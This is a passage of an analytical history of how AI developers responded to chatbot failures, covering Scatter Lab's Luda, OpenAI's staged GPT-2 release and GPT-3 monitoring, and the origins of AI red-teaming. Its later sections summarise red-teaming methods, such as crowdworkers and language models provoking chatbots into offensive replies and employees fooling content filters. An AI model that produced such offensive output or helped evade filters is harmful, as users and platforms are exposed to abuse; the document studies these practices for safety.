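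Like Microsoft, Scatter Lab tested its chatbot, Luda, before releasing it. In Kim and Chea's interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021), chief executive Kim Jong-youn described a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people. The company picked biased and violent words out of those conversations and banned Luda from using them. After the release, 820,000 people talked to Luda, and users found many other ways to get discriminatory replies.

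Kim also knew about Tay. According to The Asia Business Daily, he mentioned it on the company's blog on 8 January while defending Luda, and wrote that keywords alone could not block every inappropriate conversation. He proposed to teach Luda which language was bad, and expected the first results within three months. But when the company suspended Luda on 11 January, it said it was adding newly discovered expressions and keywords to its filters.

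South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January and announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations of privacy law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. The main question was whether users had consented. Scatter Lab relied on a clause in its apps' terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that users could not have guessed from those words that their private messages would train a chatbot.

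The commission's other findings went beyond Luda. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that still contained 22 first names and 34 locations. Some of the messages had been there since October 2019, more than a year before Luda became public.

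Scatter Lab and the commission disagreed about how well the company had protected its users. In January the company said it had already removed names, telephone numbers and addresses. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used the messages for training without deleting or encrypting these details. Both could be partly right if the company had cleaned the database of replies but not the text it used for training. Kim told Kim and Chea that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were doctored or obscured, a claim outsiders can't check.

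### The second Luda

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on 27 October 2022, 21 months after suspending it. Seungjin Lee lists the main changes in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. A language model now wrote each reply, whereas the old Luda repeated sentences from a store of real messages. Scatter Lab also replaced identifying details in the training data, added a program to detect abusive users, and introduced a system of penalties for them. When someone attacked a minority, Luda could give a prepared answer such as "Isn't that a prejudice?", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*.

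These remedies closely match the faults. In August 2021, more than a year before the relaunch, Kim said the company was training Luda to say "completely new sentences" because people could still feel that filtered messages were their own. His explanation links the change to the privacy complaint. Chatbot developers were moving to generated replies anyway, so Scatter Lab might have made the same switch without a scandal, though probably for a different reason. Generated replies also don't fully solve the privacy problem, since language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text word for word.

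Scatter Lab discarded the old training data, but part of the new data still came from users of Science of Love. Kim said the company was asking them to consent again to its use of their conversations. He also said that outside experts regularly evaluated how the company removed identifying details. Scatter Lab kept using private messages, but the failure changed the terms on which it did so.

Scatter Lab tested the second Luda against the previous model from 4 to 23 October 2022. Most of the results it announced were about popularity, such as users talking to the new model about 40% more each week and sending it more photographs. But the company had also set a target that 99% of replies should be safe, and in a random sample 99.56% were. About one reply in 230 was therefore unsafe, four times the rate at which BlenderBot 3's users flagged replies as inappropriate. Reviewers checking a sample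 will notice things that users don't bother to report, though, so Luda wasn't necessarily worse.

Scatter Lab had tested with users before, and its six-month pilot in 2020 was much longer than the three-week test. The numerical target is more interesting, because a company that sets a target in advance can fail to meet it. We don't know whether Scatter Lab would have delayed the launch at 98.9%.

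Ha Joo-young, Scatter Lab's lawyer, later linked the changes to the failure. "We could not afford another mistake," Ha told Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, and listed new ways of anonymising data, outside experts and a redefined product. A company lawyer has an incentive to give this account, but the dates and details of the relaunch are consistent with it.

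By then Scatter Lab had repaired the faults that caused the 2021 scandal, but had built a product with different ones. This was Zeta, now its main product, an app in which users talk and flirt with fictional characters. It had close to a million users, mostly teenagers, who spent an average of 2 hours 46 minutes a day on it. Moon's newspaper, The Korea Herald, found it easy to steer one character into erotic exchanges. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in October that Scatter Lab would limit young users to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month. In November Zeta was missing from Apple's App Store, and ZDNet Korea suggested that Apple's stricter reviews of AI content might be the reason.

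### Did the penalty make the difference?

Scatter Lab faced a regulator and Meta mainly faced criticism, but the dates of Scatter Lab's response don't clearly show that companies change because of legal penalties and not criticism. On 15 January 2021, more than three months before the fine, Scatter Lab said that it would discard Luda's database and conversation model, according to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The company gave users' concerns as its reason. The commission had begun investigating three days before the announcement, however, so the company may already have expected a penalty.

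The fine was small, about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* reported that the telecom company invested 15 billion won in Scatter Lab in 2023, about 145 times the fine. The commission's ruling on consent probably mattered more than the fine, because Scatter Lab could not lawfully build another chatbot in the same way.

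Scatter Lab may still face a larger bill. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay people who had sued it up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, and rejected its argument that training Luda counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed. The ruling came too late to influence the second Luda, but it could make other companies more careful.

Meta and Scatter Lab also differed in ways unrelated to the law. Luda was Scatter Lab's best-known product, and the scandal nearly destroyed the company. Galactica was a research project at one of the richest companies in the world, which could close the demo and lose almost nothing. Scatter Lab's fault was also easier to fix, because a company can ask people for consent, but nobody in 2022 knew how to stop a language model from inventing things. With only two companies, any of these differences could explain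 why Scatter Lab changed more.

Comparisons within each company are more useful because they hold some of these differences fixed. The commission punished Scatter Lab for its use of data, not for Luda's remarks about minorities, yet the company worked on both problems. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online through a week of bad press but closed Galactica after three days of it. No regulator forced either decision. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as a chatbot that might say foolish things, while people expected Galactica to get the science right.

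Meta's release of Llama 2 shows that a company doesn't always become more closed after a failure, and Luda's prepared answers about prejudice show that a company may fix a fault that no regulator has punished. Two cases can't show how often either happens. To separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of a company's size, we would need a small company that faced only criticism. Latitude comes close, since it added its filter to AI Dungeon without being fined, but it also had to satisfy OpenAI, which could cut off its access.

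## Did staged release come from chatbot failures?

OpenAI had that hold over Latitude because it had never published GPT-3's weights. It first held back a language model in February 2019, when it published a small version of GPT-2 and waited months to release the larger ones. No chatbot failure seems to have prompted that decision. OpenAI's staff feared that other people might misuse the model, and they acted before anyone had. Most of what OpenAI says it learned afterwards came from watching how customers used GPT-3.

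### How OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few lines, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, said the company was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision an experiment.

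*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI came to adopt staged release. It draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, mostly with AI researchers. Shevlane uses pseudonyms for most interviewees, including two members of OpenAI, Cameron and Robin.

The idea of withholding research was older than GPT-2. In August 2016, less than five months after Tay's failure, the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote that the most important issue in AI safety was malicious use by people. His examples, in the passage Shevlane quotes, were targeted assassinations and programs that get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. In 2018 OpenAI staff joined academics, many from Oxford and Cambridge, in writing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing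 a finding or withhold it. Soon afterwards OpenAI wrote in its charter, a statement of its principles, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was making that argument in public.

OpenAI therefore had the general idea before it had a model to apply it to. Staff tried GPT-2 while developing it in 2018, and many found its writing worrying. Cameron remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release it before the US midterm elections that November. Another member of OpenAI mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. That winter Cameron used GPT-2 to write fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the samples alarmed colleagues further.

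Besides fearing misuse, OpenAI wanted to "take a stance", Cameron said, because researchers would need new publishing habits before models became more dangerous. In January 2019, a team at Google wrote that a related design might be used for "generating realistic, long articles". Cameron and others at OpenAI expected Google to pay little attention to the risks, so OpenAI had to publish first if it wanted to shape the debate.

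Tay does not come up in Shevlane's chapters on GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is some evidence that it did not influence OpenAI's release decisions, since OpenAI's staff readily named other public events that had worried them. But Shevlane was mainly studying how the research field reacted, and had limited access to OpenAI's internal discussions. Cameron's recollection of the decision also dates from 2020, when Microsoft was already an investor in OpenAI, and people are often tactful about an investor's past failures.

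The design of the GPT-2 release is better evidence of what OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI did list "abusive" text among its concerns, and Tay had produced plenty of that. But OpenAI let anyone download the small GPT-2, with no filter on its output. A small language model can produce a racist remark about as easily as a large one, but it is worse at writing a page of convincing false news. Holding back only the larger models therefore makes sense as a precaution against mass-produced propaganda, but very little sense as a way to prevent another Tay.

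The spread of misinformation on Facebook, a public scandal unrelated to chatbots, contributed to OpenAI's decision to stage the release. Otherwise, the evidence suggests that the decision was a precaution. Nobody had yet used a language model to flood the internet with false stories, but OpenAI's staff thought somebody might.

### Four releases in nine months

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI published |
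|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the larger models' writing; a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Early findings from outside researchers; a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A final report |

The table makes the process look more planned than it was. In February OpenAI said only that it was releasing a small model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to call this a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. Each release was meant to show how people used a weaker model before a stronger one became available. If people misused the small models, OpenAI could respond while it still had larger ones to withhold.

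OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger GPT-2 models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after further training on a particular subject.

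In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also reported that detectors were right only about 90% to 95% of the time, and estimated that a useful one would need to reach at least 99.9%. The difference matters because most text is genuine. On a website with a million genuine posts, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of them, while one with an error rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000.

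In the post releasing a model twice the size of the previous one, OpenAI said these findings had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The lack of any known misuse of GPT-2 seems to have mattered more. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from that summer, reports as one of the main results that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions then available. OpenAI had looked partly by watching anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It's hard to know how reliable this search was, because OpenAI's own research had just shown that machine-written text is difficult to recognise, and a propagandist has no reason to say which program wrote it.

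Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy explained the dangers in more detail but did not persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that it mattered whether a lab could ask for time without other people undercutting it. Leahy decided not to publish his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

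On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University did. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the full model in November.

OpenAI paused between releases to look for harm, so the staged release was more than a gradual rollout. It also said in August that misuse of the latest model, or a partner's findings, could still change its plans. No such evidence turned up, so we don't know whether it would have stopped, and by November stopping would have achieved little.

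### Was the delay needless, or for show?

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the initial academic reaction to OpenAI's decision as largely negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. OpenAI had also let journalists try GPT-2 before most researchers could, which made the reaction worse.

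The first complaint had some basis. GPT-2 used known methods on a larger scale, and a professor at New York University said that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. A comparable model took six months to appear online, but the Brown students thought a patient person could train a copy for under $10,000. Google gave them free computing power because it wanted people to train large models on its chips.

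The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. OpenAI was turning from a non-profit into a company that needed investors, and the delay made GPT-2 famous. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn that its model is dangerously capable without seeming to boast, so the announcement would have looked like hype whatever the motive. The 2018 report and the charter suggest the concern was real, because OpenAI's staff had committed themselves to it before they had GPT-2 to promote. But Cameron and Robin both said the decision was partly symbolic. Critics were right to call it a gesture, but it was aimed at other researchers at least as much as at the press.

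Rowan Zellers, who led a project at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, raised a more practical objection. His team trained Grover, a model like GPT-2 that specialised in fake news, and found that it was also good at detecting its own output. Zellers thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from the people who could build defences. OpenAI had offered his group only limited access, which was one reason they built their own. Robin answered that technical researchers could help with detection but knew little about how someone might use such a model to topple a government. Both had a point, and four partner groups were too few to cover either the technical or the political questions.

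OpenAI's best reply to its critics was that some labs had followed its example. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had reproduced GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized copy. Several companies gave reasons for holding back that had little to do with any failure. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, thought it would be unfair to OpenAI to publish first. According to Cameron, the chipmaker Nvidia withheld its own large model to avoid bad publicity.

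Microsoft's case is the closest to Tay. In late 2019 its researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, but left out the short piece of code that turns the model's predictions into replies. They warned that it could produce offensive text. Microsoft had an obvious reason to fear that after Tay, and withholding the code addressed that risk. The precaution was weak, though, because anyone could find substitute code online, and one of the researchers linked to some. The warning that Shevlane quotes does not mention Tay, and the researchers did not give an interview. They may have been thinking of Tay, or of the argument over GPT-2 that had been going on all year. It is also unclear whether Tay influenced Google's decision two months later not to publish Meena, which Shevlane lists among cases of labs holding back after GPT-2.

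### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began offering access to it in June. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not plan to publish the weights at all, and people had to join a waiting list to use the model through its interface.

Customers could not launch a product built on GPT-3 until OpenAI had reviewed it. OpenAI refused uses such as political messaging, adult content and posting on social media, as well as products so open-ended that anyone could use GPT-3 for anything. Staff sometimes tried products after launch. By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day, so OpenAI also used programs to look for forbidden uses, including one that recognised political text.

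Robin described the interface as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI had learned from that release that it could not take a model back once people had downloaded it, and that other groups could copy a model of that size within months. An interface solved the first problem because OpenAI could cut off a customer or change a rule at any time. GPT-3's size made it harder to copy. Training it cost an estimated $5 million, and in February 2022 the largest public copy, from a volunteer group that Leahy helped to lead, was only about a ninth as big.

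These lessons came from a release, not a scandal. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the model behind an interface, since a company can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download. Cameron told Shevlane that the interface began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Colleagues soon noticed that it might be good enough to sell, and OpenAI had an incentive to show Microsoft, its new investor, that it could make money.

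Most features of the interface fit both motives. Accounts and usage limits discourage abuse and also stop a competitor from collecting enough of GPT-3's output to train a copy. Decisions that lost OpenAI business are better evidence of its motives. It turned away paying customers with political or sexual products and made the rest wait for a review, which Robin said was rare among companies selling this kind of access. Some of that may have been to protect OpenAI's reputation, but a company interested only in sales would have done less of it. Shevlane suspects that OpenAI would have kept the weights of GPT-3 private for a long time even without a product to sell.

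Shevlane also argues that labs tend to start with the controls they have and then worry about the risks those controls can address. When OpenAI could choose only which size of GPT-2 to publish, it talked mainly about fake text produced in bulk. With an interface, it could forbid particular uses, and its rules soon covered medical diagnosis, search-engine spam and sorting people by race or sex. GPT-2 could probably have done some of those things too. If Shevlane is right, a lab's list of dangers is a poor guide to which past failures influenced it.

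### What monitoring caught and missed

Two episodes show how OpenAI learned from the interface. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, persuaded someone with access to run his prompts through GPT-3. He posted the resulting self-help articles online without saying that a program had written them, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped after two weeks because he had made his point. The text itself broke no rules, and OpenAI could not see where it was posted.

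Cameron told Shevlane that "the Liam stuff", among other things, led OpenAI to explain much more to developers about what was and wasn't appropriate. Here an insider names an incident and says what changed because of it. That kind of evidence is missing for Tay at most companies. The change was modest, and the incident embarrassed OpenAI only slightly.

The other episode, AI Dungeon, was the only public failure, as defined here, that involved OpenAI's own model. Through its monitoring, OpenAI found that some players were writing sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude for the filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin said OpenAI had anticipated problems with political content but was "somewhat surprised" by this.

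Scandal and monitoring are hard to separate because they concern the same event. OpenAI might have learned of the problem only from the press if it had not been monitoring, and it might have asked for the same filter with less urgency if there had been no press coverage. Either way, OpenAI's planning had missed the problem because it had prepared for propaganda, which was not what its customers' users wanted.

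### The 2022 statements

In March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which drew on nearly two years of running the interface. OpenAI had found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It had limited how much GPT-3 could write at once because people running past influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think the greater risk might be short posts that draw attention to misleading material.

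This is a clear example of learning from monitored use rather than from a scandal. OpenAI based a restriction on a theory, measured the result, found that the restriction targeted the wrong thing, and changed its mind.

The misuses OpenAI did find included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be, but it didn't say which examples were which. If the racist role-play surprised OpenAI, people there can't have been thinking much about Tay, whose users had done roughly the same thing in 2016.

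In June 2022 OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, issued joint principles for deploying language models. The companies recommended that developers publish rules for use and enforce them through measures such as filters, monitoring and approval of products before launch. They also recommended that developers test models for harmful behaviour, document their weaknesses and share what they learn about misuse. All of this resembles what OpenAI was already doing with GPT-3.

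The other two companies had largely copied OpenAI's approach before they endorsed it. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's charter, apparently because whoever drafted the terms had OpenAI's documents open. A practice can spread this way without each company having a failure of its own, or even thinking about anyone else's. The principles also suited the three companies' business. All of them sold access to models that ran on their own computers, and a lab that publishes its weights can't monitor or approve what people do with them.

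### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" with no waiting list. This was a much bolder launch than those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four steps, and GPT-3, which people had to apply to use. It led Google to rush out its own chatbot.

OpenAI described ChatGPT's launch as a step in "iterative deployment", which meant releasing a system, watching how people used it and adjusting it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had defended this approach on a panel in 2021, saying that a lab could not build a very powerful system in isolation and be sure it was safe before launching it. Microsoft's Peter Lee had made a similar argument after Tay, but OpenAI had spent two years building the means to act on what it saw. ChatGPT did not learn from users as it talked to them, each conversation was private, and OpenAI could change the model or its filters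 for everyone at once.

In the announcement, OpenAI credited ChatGPT's safeguards to lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model. It had also trained the chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which made harmful or false statements less likely. These lessons again came from monitored use, and the announcement did not mention any other company's chatbot. OpenAI had little reason to bring up Tay at a launch, so this omission is weaker evidence than the omission in Shevlane's interviews.

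OpenAI launched ChatGPT 13 days after Meta closed Galactica's demo. ChatGPT also made things up in a confident tone, which OpenAI listed first among its limitations. If anyone at OpenAI had taken Galactica as a warning against launching to the public, there was time to postpone the free preview or put it behind a waiting list. They might instead have concluded that Meta's mistake was to promise reliable science, and that people would forgive a chatbot's errors if they were told it could be wrong.

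## Did red-teaming come from chatbot failures?

Staged release gives a lab time to notice a model's faults while only some people have access to it. Red-teaming can reveal those faults sooner. The practice is much older than chatbots, and companies' AI red teams grew mainly out of computer security. There is little sign that Tay prompted them. Researchers in a separate line of work on chatbots often cite Tay, but mostly as an example, and they built their tests from other material.

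### From the Cold War to company AI red teams

The term "red team" comes from US military exercises during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies. Ray writes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article on Microsoft's website, that security specialists borrowed the term a few decades ago for people who attack a company's systems to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that by 2020 this was standard practice for critical software, and that the US government required it of its suppliers. A large software company therefore had good reason to run red teams whether or not its chatbots failed.

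Microsoft dates its AI Red Team to 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team grew out of the company's existing red teams. At first it looked mainly for ordinary security holes and inputs that would fool older kinds of machine-learning models. Yet Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, wrote with colleagues in 2020 that Facebook had been the first company to start an AI red team, and that for others this was an "unexplored area".

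In a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar described his team as the industry's first to focus on AI. Facebook and Microsoft can't both have been first, but his two accounts may differ mainly in what they count as red-teaming. The 2020 paper defines it as an independent security team exploiting a system by any means possible. A few people at Microsoft may have started studying attacks on AI in 2018, with work such as the catalogue of machine-learning failures that Siva Kumar co-wrote in 2019, and begun regularly attacking the company's own products only later. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the team's operations only from 2021. Alternatively, the 2020 paper may have left Microsoft out because it was about what other organisations lacked.

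Other sources don't settle the date. ABES, a Brazilian software trade association, published a version of Ray's article that gives 2019 as the founding year. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) also dates the teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google to 2019 or later. A company describing its own past has some incentive to give the earliest date it can defend.

All of these dates come after Tay, but in his column Siva Kumar credits the team's creation to academics who had warned since 2002 that AI systems were insecure, and to the example of security red teams. He also singles out an experiment, which he dates to 2016, that made an image-recognition program mistake a panda for a gibbon. He doesn't mention Tay, his own employer's chatbot, which failed that same year. Ray's article, which quotes him, doesn't mention Tay either. In 2023 Microsoft said it had started the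 team because AI systems had become "more prevalent".

The 2020 paper comes closest to crediting Tay. Siva Kumar and colleagues list it with attacks on systems from Google, Amazon and Tesla as four examples of why companies should protect their machine learning. The team's founder evidently saw Tay as a security problem, so it may well have influenced him. But he was using the example to persuade other organisations, and he did not say that it had persuaded Microsoft.

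The team's early work is better evidence than what its founder mentioned or left out. If Microsoft had created the team because of Tay, we would expect it to have started by testing chatbots for offensive replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team was still concentrating on application security in 2021, five years after Tay. According to Ray, a different Microsoft group, under Forough Poursabzi, was studying whether text-generating systems could cause harms like offensive replies, and the two groups later worked together.

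If an old embarrassment at Microsoft did lead to the team's creation, the Code Red worm is a better candidate. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper to argue that companies should extend the security process that followed the worm to cover machine learning.

Facebook's red team began with a 2018 contest run by Cristian Canton, who went on to lead the team. Employees spent three days competing to find the most striking way to fool the company's automated content filters, according to WIRED's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). One group fooled the hate speech filters. Another found a way to get pornography past the filters, which Facebook did not treat as urgent. WIRED reported that Instagram users were doing the same thing in early 2019, and Facebook's engineers had to retrain the system. Canton said the contest inspired him to make this work his "day job".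 The team therefore grew out of worries about what people posted on Facebook, rather than what a chatbot might say.

Google's ProFair programme tested whether products treated people differently because of characteristics such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. One example in Tech Brew was checking whether an image classifier worked equally well on different skin tones. That is close to the fault behind Google Photos' racist label in 2015, so Photos is a better guess than Tay for what the programme's staff had in mind. Tech Brew, however, attributes the companies' teams to a broader push for AI ethics in boardrooms and Congress. Neither Google nor Microsoft would tell Tech Brew what share of their projects went through this testing.

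### Tay in research on chatbots

People who built chatbots had more reason to think about Tay than security specialists did. Five papers published between 2019 and 2022 show how researchers turned hostile conversation into a testing method, and how much importance they gave Tay.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, tried to build a program that could recognise offensive messages even when people tried to evade it. They asked crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, to write offensive messages that the program would mark as safe. They then retrained the program on those messages and had people attack it again, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each.

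The researchers scored each program on a scale that combines how much offensive text it catches with how often the text it flags is offensive, with 100 as a perfect score. On messages written to fool such programs, the retrained program scored 67.6, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. The retrained program did slightly worse on ordinary offensive messages, with 83.7 against 88.0.

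The researchers mention in one sentence of their introduction that attacks on Tay led its developers to shut it down. They took their method from work on writing secure programs, in which one group builds software and another tries to break it, so this line of research also goes back partly to computer security.

A year later, Facebook researchers applied the same idea to chatbots themselves. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, then used some of the 5,784 conversations to train a filter. In a deliberately hard test, an early version of Facebook's BlenderBot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time without the filter and 94.4% with it, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. The crowdworkers got better at provoking the bots with practice, both within a conversation and from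 one to the next.

In their survey of earlier work, Xu and colleagues cite an academic commentary on Tay and conclude that any chatbot facing the public has to withstand attack. But they also cite a 2015 study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Older studies had suggested that one in ten conversations with a chatbot might contain unprovoked abuse. Even if Microsoft had never launched Tay, a researcher could have learned from these studies that users would be hostile. Facebook also had a more immediate problem. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the 2021 version of Xu and colleagues' paper, reports serious safety issues in three chatbots and language models of the time, including the company's own BlenderBot.

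The most visible tribute to Tay is a name. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sorted chatbots' faults into three kinds:

- In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", a chatbot produces harmful content itself.
- In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", it agrees with something harmful that a user has said. The researchers named this after a chatbot from the 1960s, and took their example from a test of Microsoft's Zo.
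- In the "Impostor effect", it gives dangerous advice on a matter such as medicine.

They also mention Lee Luda, both as a bot that users could manipulate and as a warning about privacy. With these categories, they offer a framework for deciding whether to release a model and some simple tests to run first.

The name doesn't fit Tay perfectly, since Tay's habit of repeating users' words is closer to the parroting that the researchers associate with ELIZA. Their stated reasons for urgency, the European Union's proposed AI law and growing public attention to responsible research, were also more recent than Tay. Others had adopted the category by the following year. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, calls it simply the "Instigator" effect and gives Tay as one of the first and best-known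 examples.

### The two papers that called it red-teaming

Tay features most prominently in a paper from DeepMind, Google's sister company. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) open *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with Peter Lee's admission that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" with Tay, which is also their first example of a harmful model. They argue that people who have to write every test by hand will miss things, as Microsoft did. Their stated aim was to reduce such oversights by having a language model write the tests.

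In the basic version, one model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke as many offensive answers as possible, the rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of those questions contained the same word, so the model was mostly exploiting one weakness. The researchers also used the method to look for leaked training data, real people's contact details, and groups that the chatbot discussed more offensively than others.

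Tay was therefore part of the researchers' stated motive, but it had little visible effect on their design. They trained their classifier on Facebook's 2020 conversations and compared their questions with ones from the same collection. They used nothing from Tay's conversations. Their main test also kept only questions, whereas the best-known way to misuse Tay was to give it an instruction. Microsoft's mistake seems to have been more in what it asked its testers to look for than in having people write the tests.

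Later that year the AI company Anthropic published a much larger set of attacks by people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. The researchers compared models of three sizes, each with four levels or kinds of safeguard. Only the models trained on people's judgements of which answers were harmful became harder to attack as they grew larger. Models that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful were hard to attack at every size, but the researchers thought this was partly because the method made the assistant evasive.

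About 50 of the crowdworkers made some 80% of the attacks, so the results depend mostly on that group. The researchers checked and found that differences between attackers could not explain their main results. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

The main text of Anthropic's paper does not mention Tay. Ganguli and colleagues justify the work by citing a long list of research on bias, leaked data, false information and other harms, and they describe Facebook's 2020 experiment as one of the closest to their own. The incident they discuss, in a footnote about whether other people might misuse their data, is GPT-4chan, a model an independent researcher had trained on 4chan posts a few months earlier.

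They were aware of the risk of public embarrassment, though. They published the attacks, but their arguments against doing so included that people might pick out the nastiest examples and cause Anthropic "negative press".

Ethan Perez, first author of DeepMind's paper, also worked on Anthropic's, and its contributors' list credits him with helping to frame it. Both papers came out in the same year, but DeepMind's opened with Tay and Anthropic's left it out. This suggests that mentioning Tay was partly a choice about how to introduce the subject.

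### How much a citation proves

Researchers usually write an introduction to convince readers that a problem matters, and Tay is a good example because it is well known in the field. They might cite it even if their project began because of their own chatbot's behaviour, a manager's request or a new dataset.

A mention of Tay is only weak evidence that Tay inspired a paper. Suppose, again as a guess, that among papers on offensive chatbots, 90% of those inspired by Tay would mention it, and 60% of the others would too. A mention is then 1.5 times as likely (0.90 ÷ 0.60) if Tay inspired the paper. If we start with even odds, a mention raises the probability that Tay inspired the paper from 50% to only 60%.

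Under the same guesses, omitting Tay is stronger evidence than mentioning it. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, which lowers the probability to 20%. That would be evidence against Tay directly inspiring Anthropic's work. It would be weaker evidence against indirect influence, because Anthropic's researchers were building on Facebook's experiment, and Facebook's researchers had Tay in mind to some degree.

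Citations can show quite well how methods and data passed from one project to the next. Facebook's 2019 method led to the conversations it collected in 2020. DeepMind trained a classifier on those conversations, and Anthropic used them as a model for its own, larger collection. The researchers describe what they took from one another, including the data. There is no such link to Tay. Facebook's researchers knew of it through academic commentaries and press reports, and DeepMind's researchers quoted Microsoft's apology.

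A set of tests built from Tay's logs would be much stronger evidence, because the messages that drew Tay's worst tweets would have shown exactly how a hostile crowd behaves. None of these five papers describes such a test set. The closest is a single offensive tweet that Dinan and colleagues quote in 2021 to illustrate the category they named after Tay. Outsiders could not easily have done more, since only Microsoft would have had complete records, but that does not apply to Microsoft's own red team.

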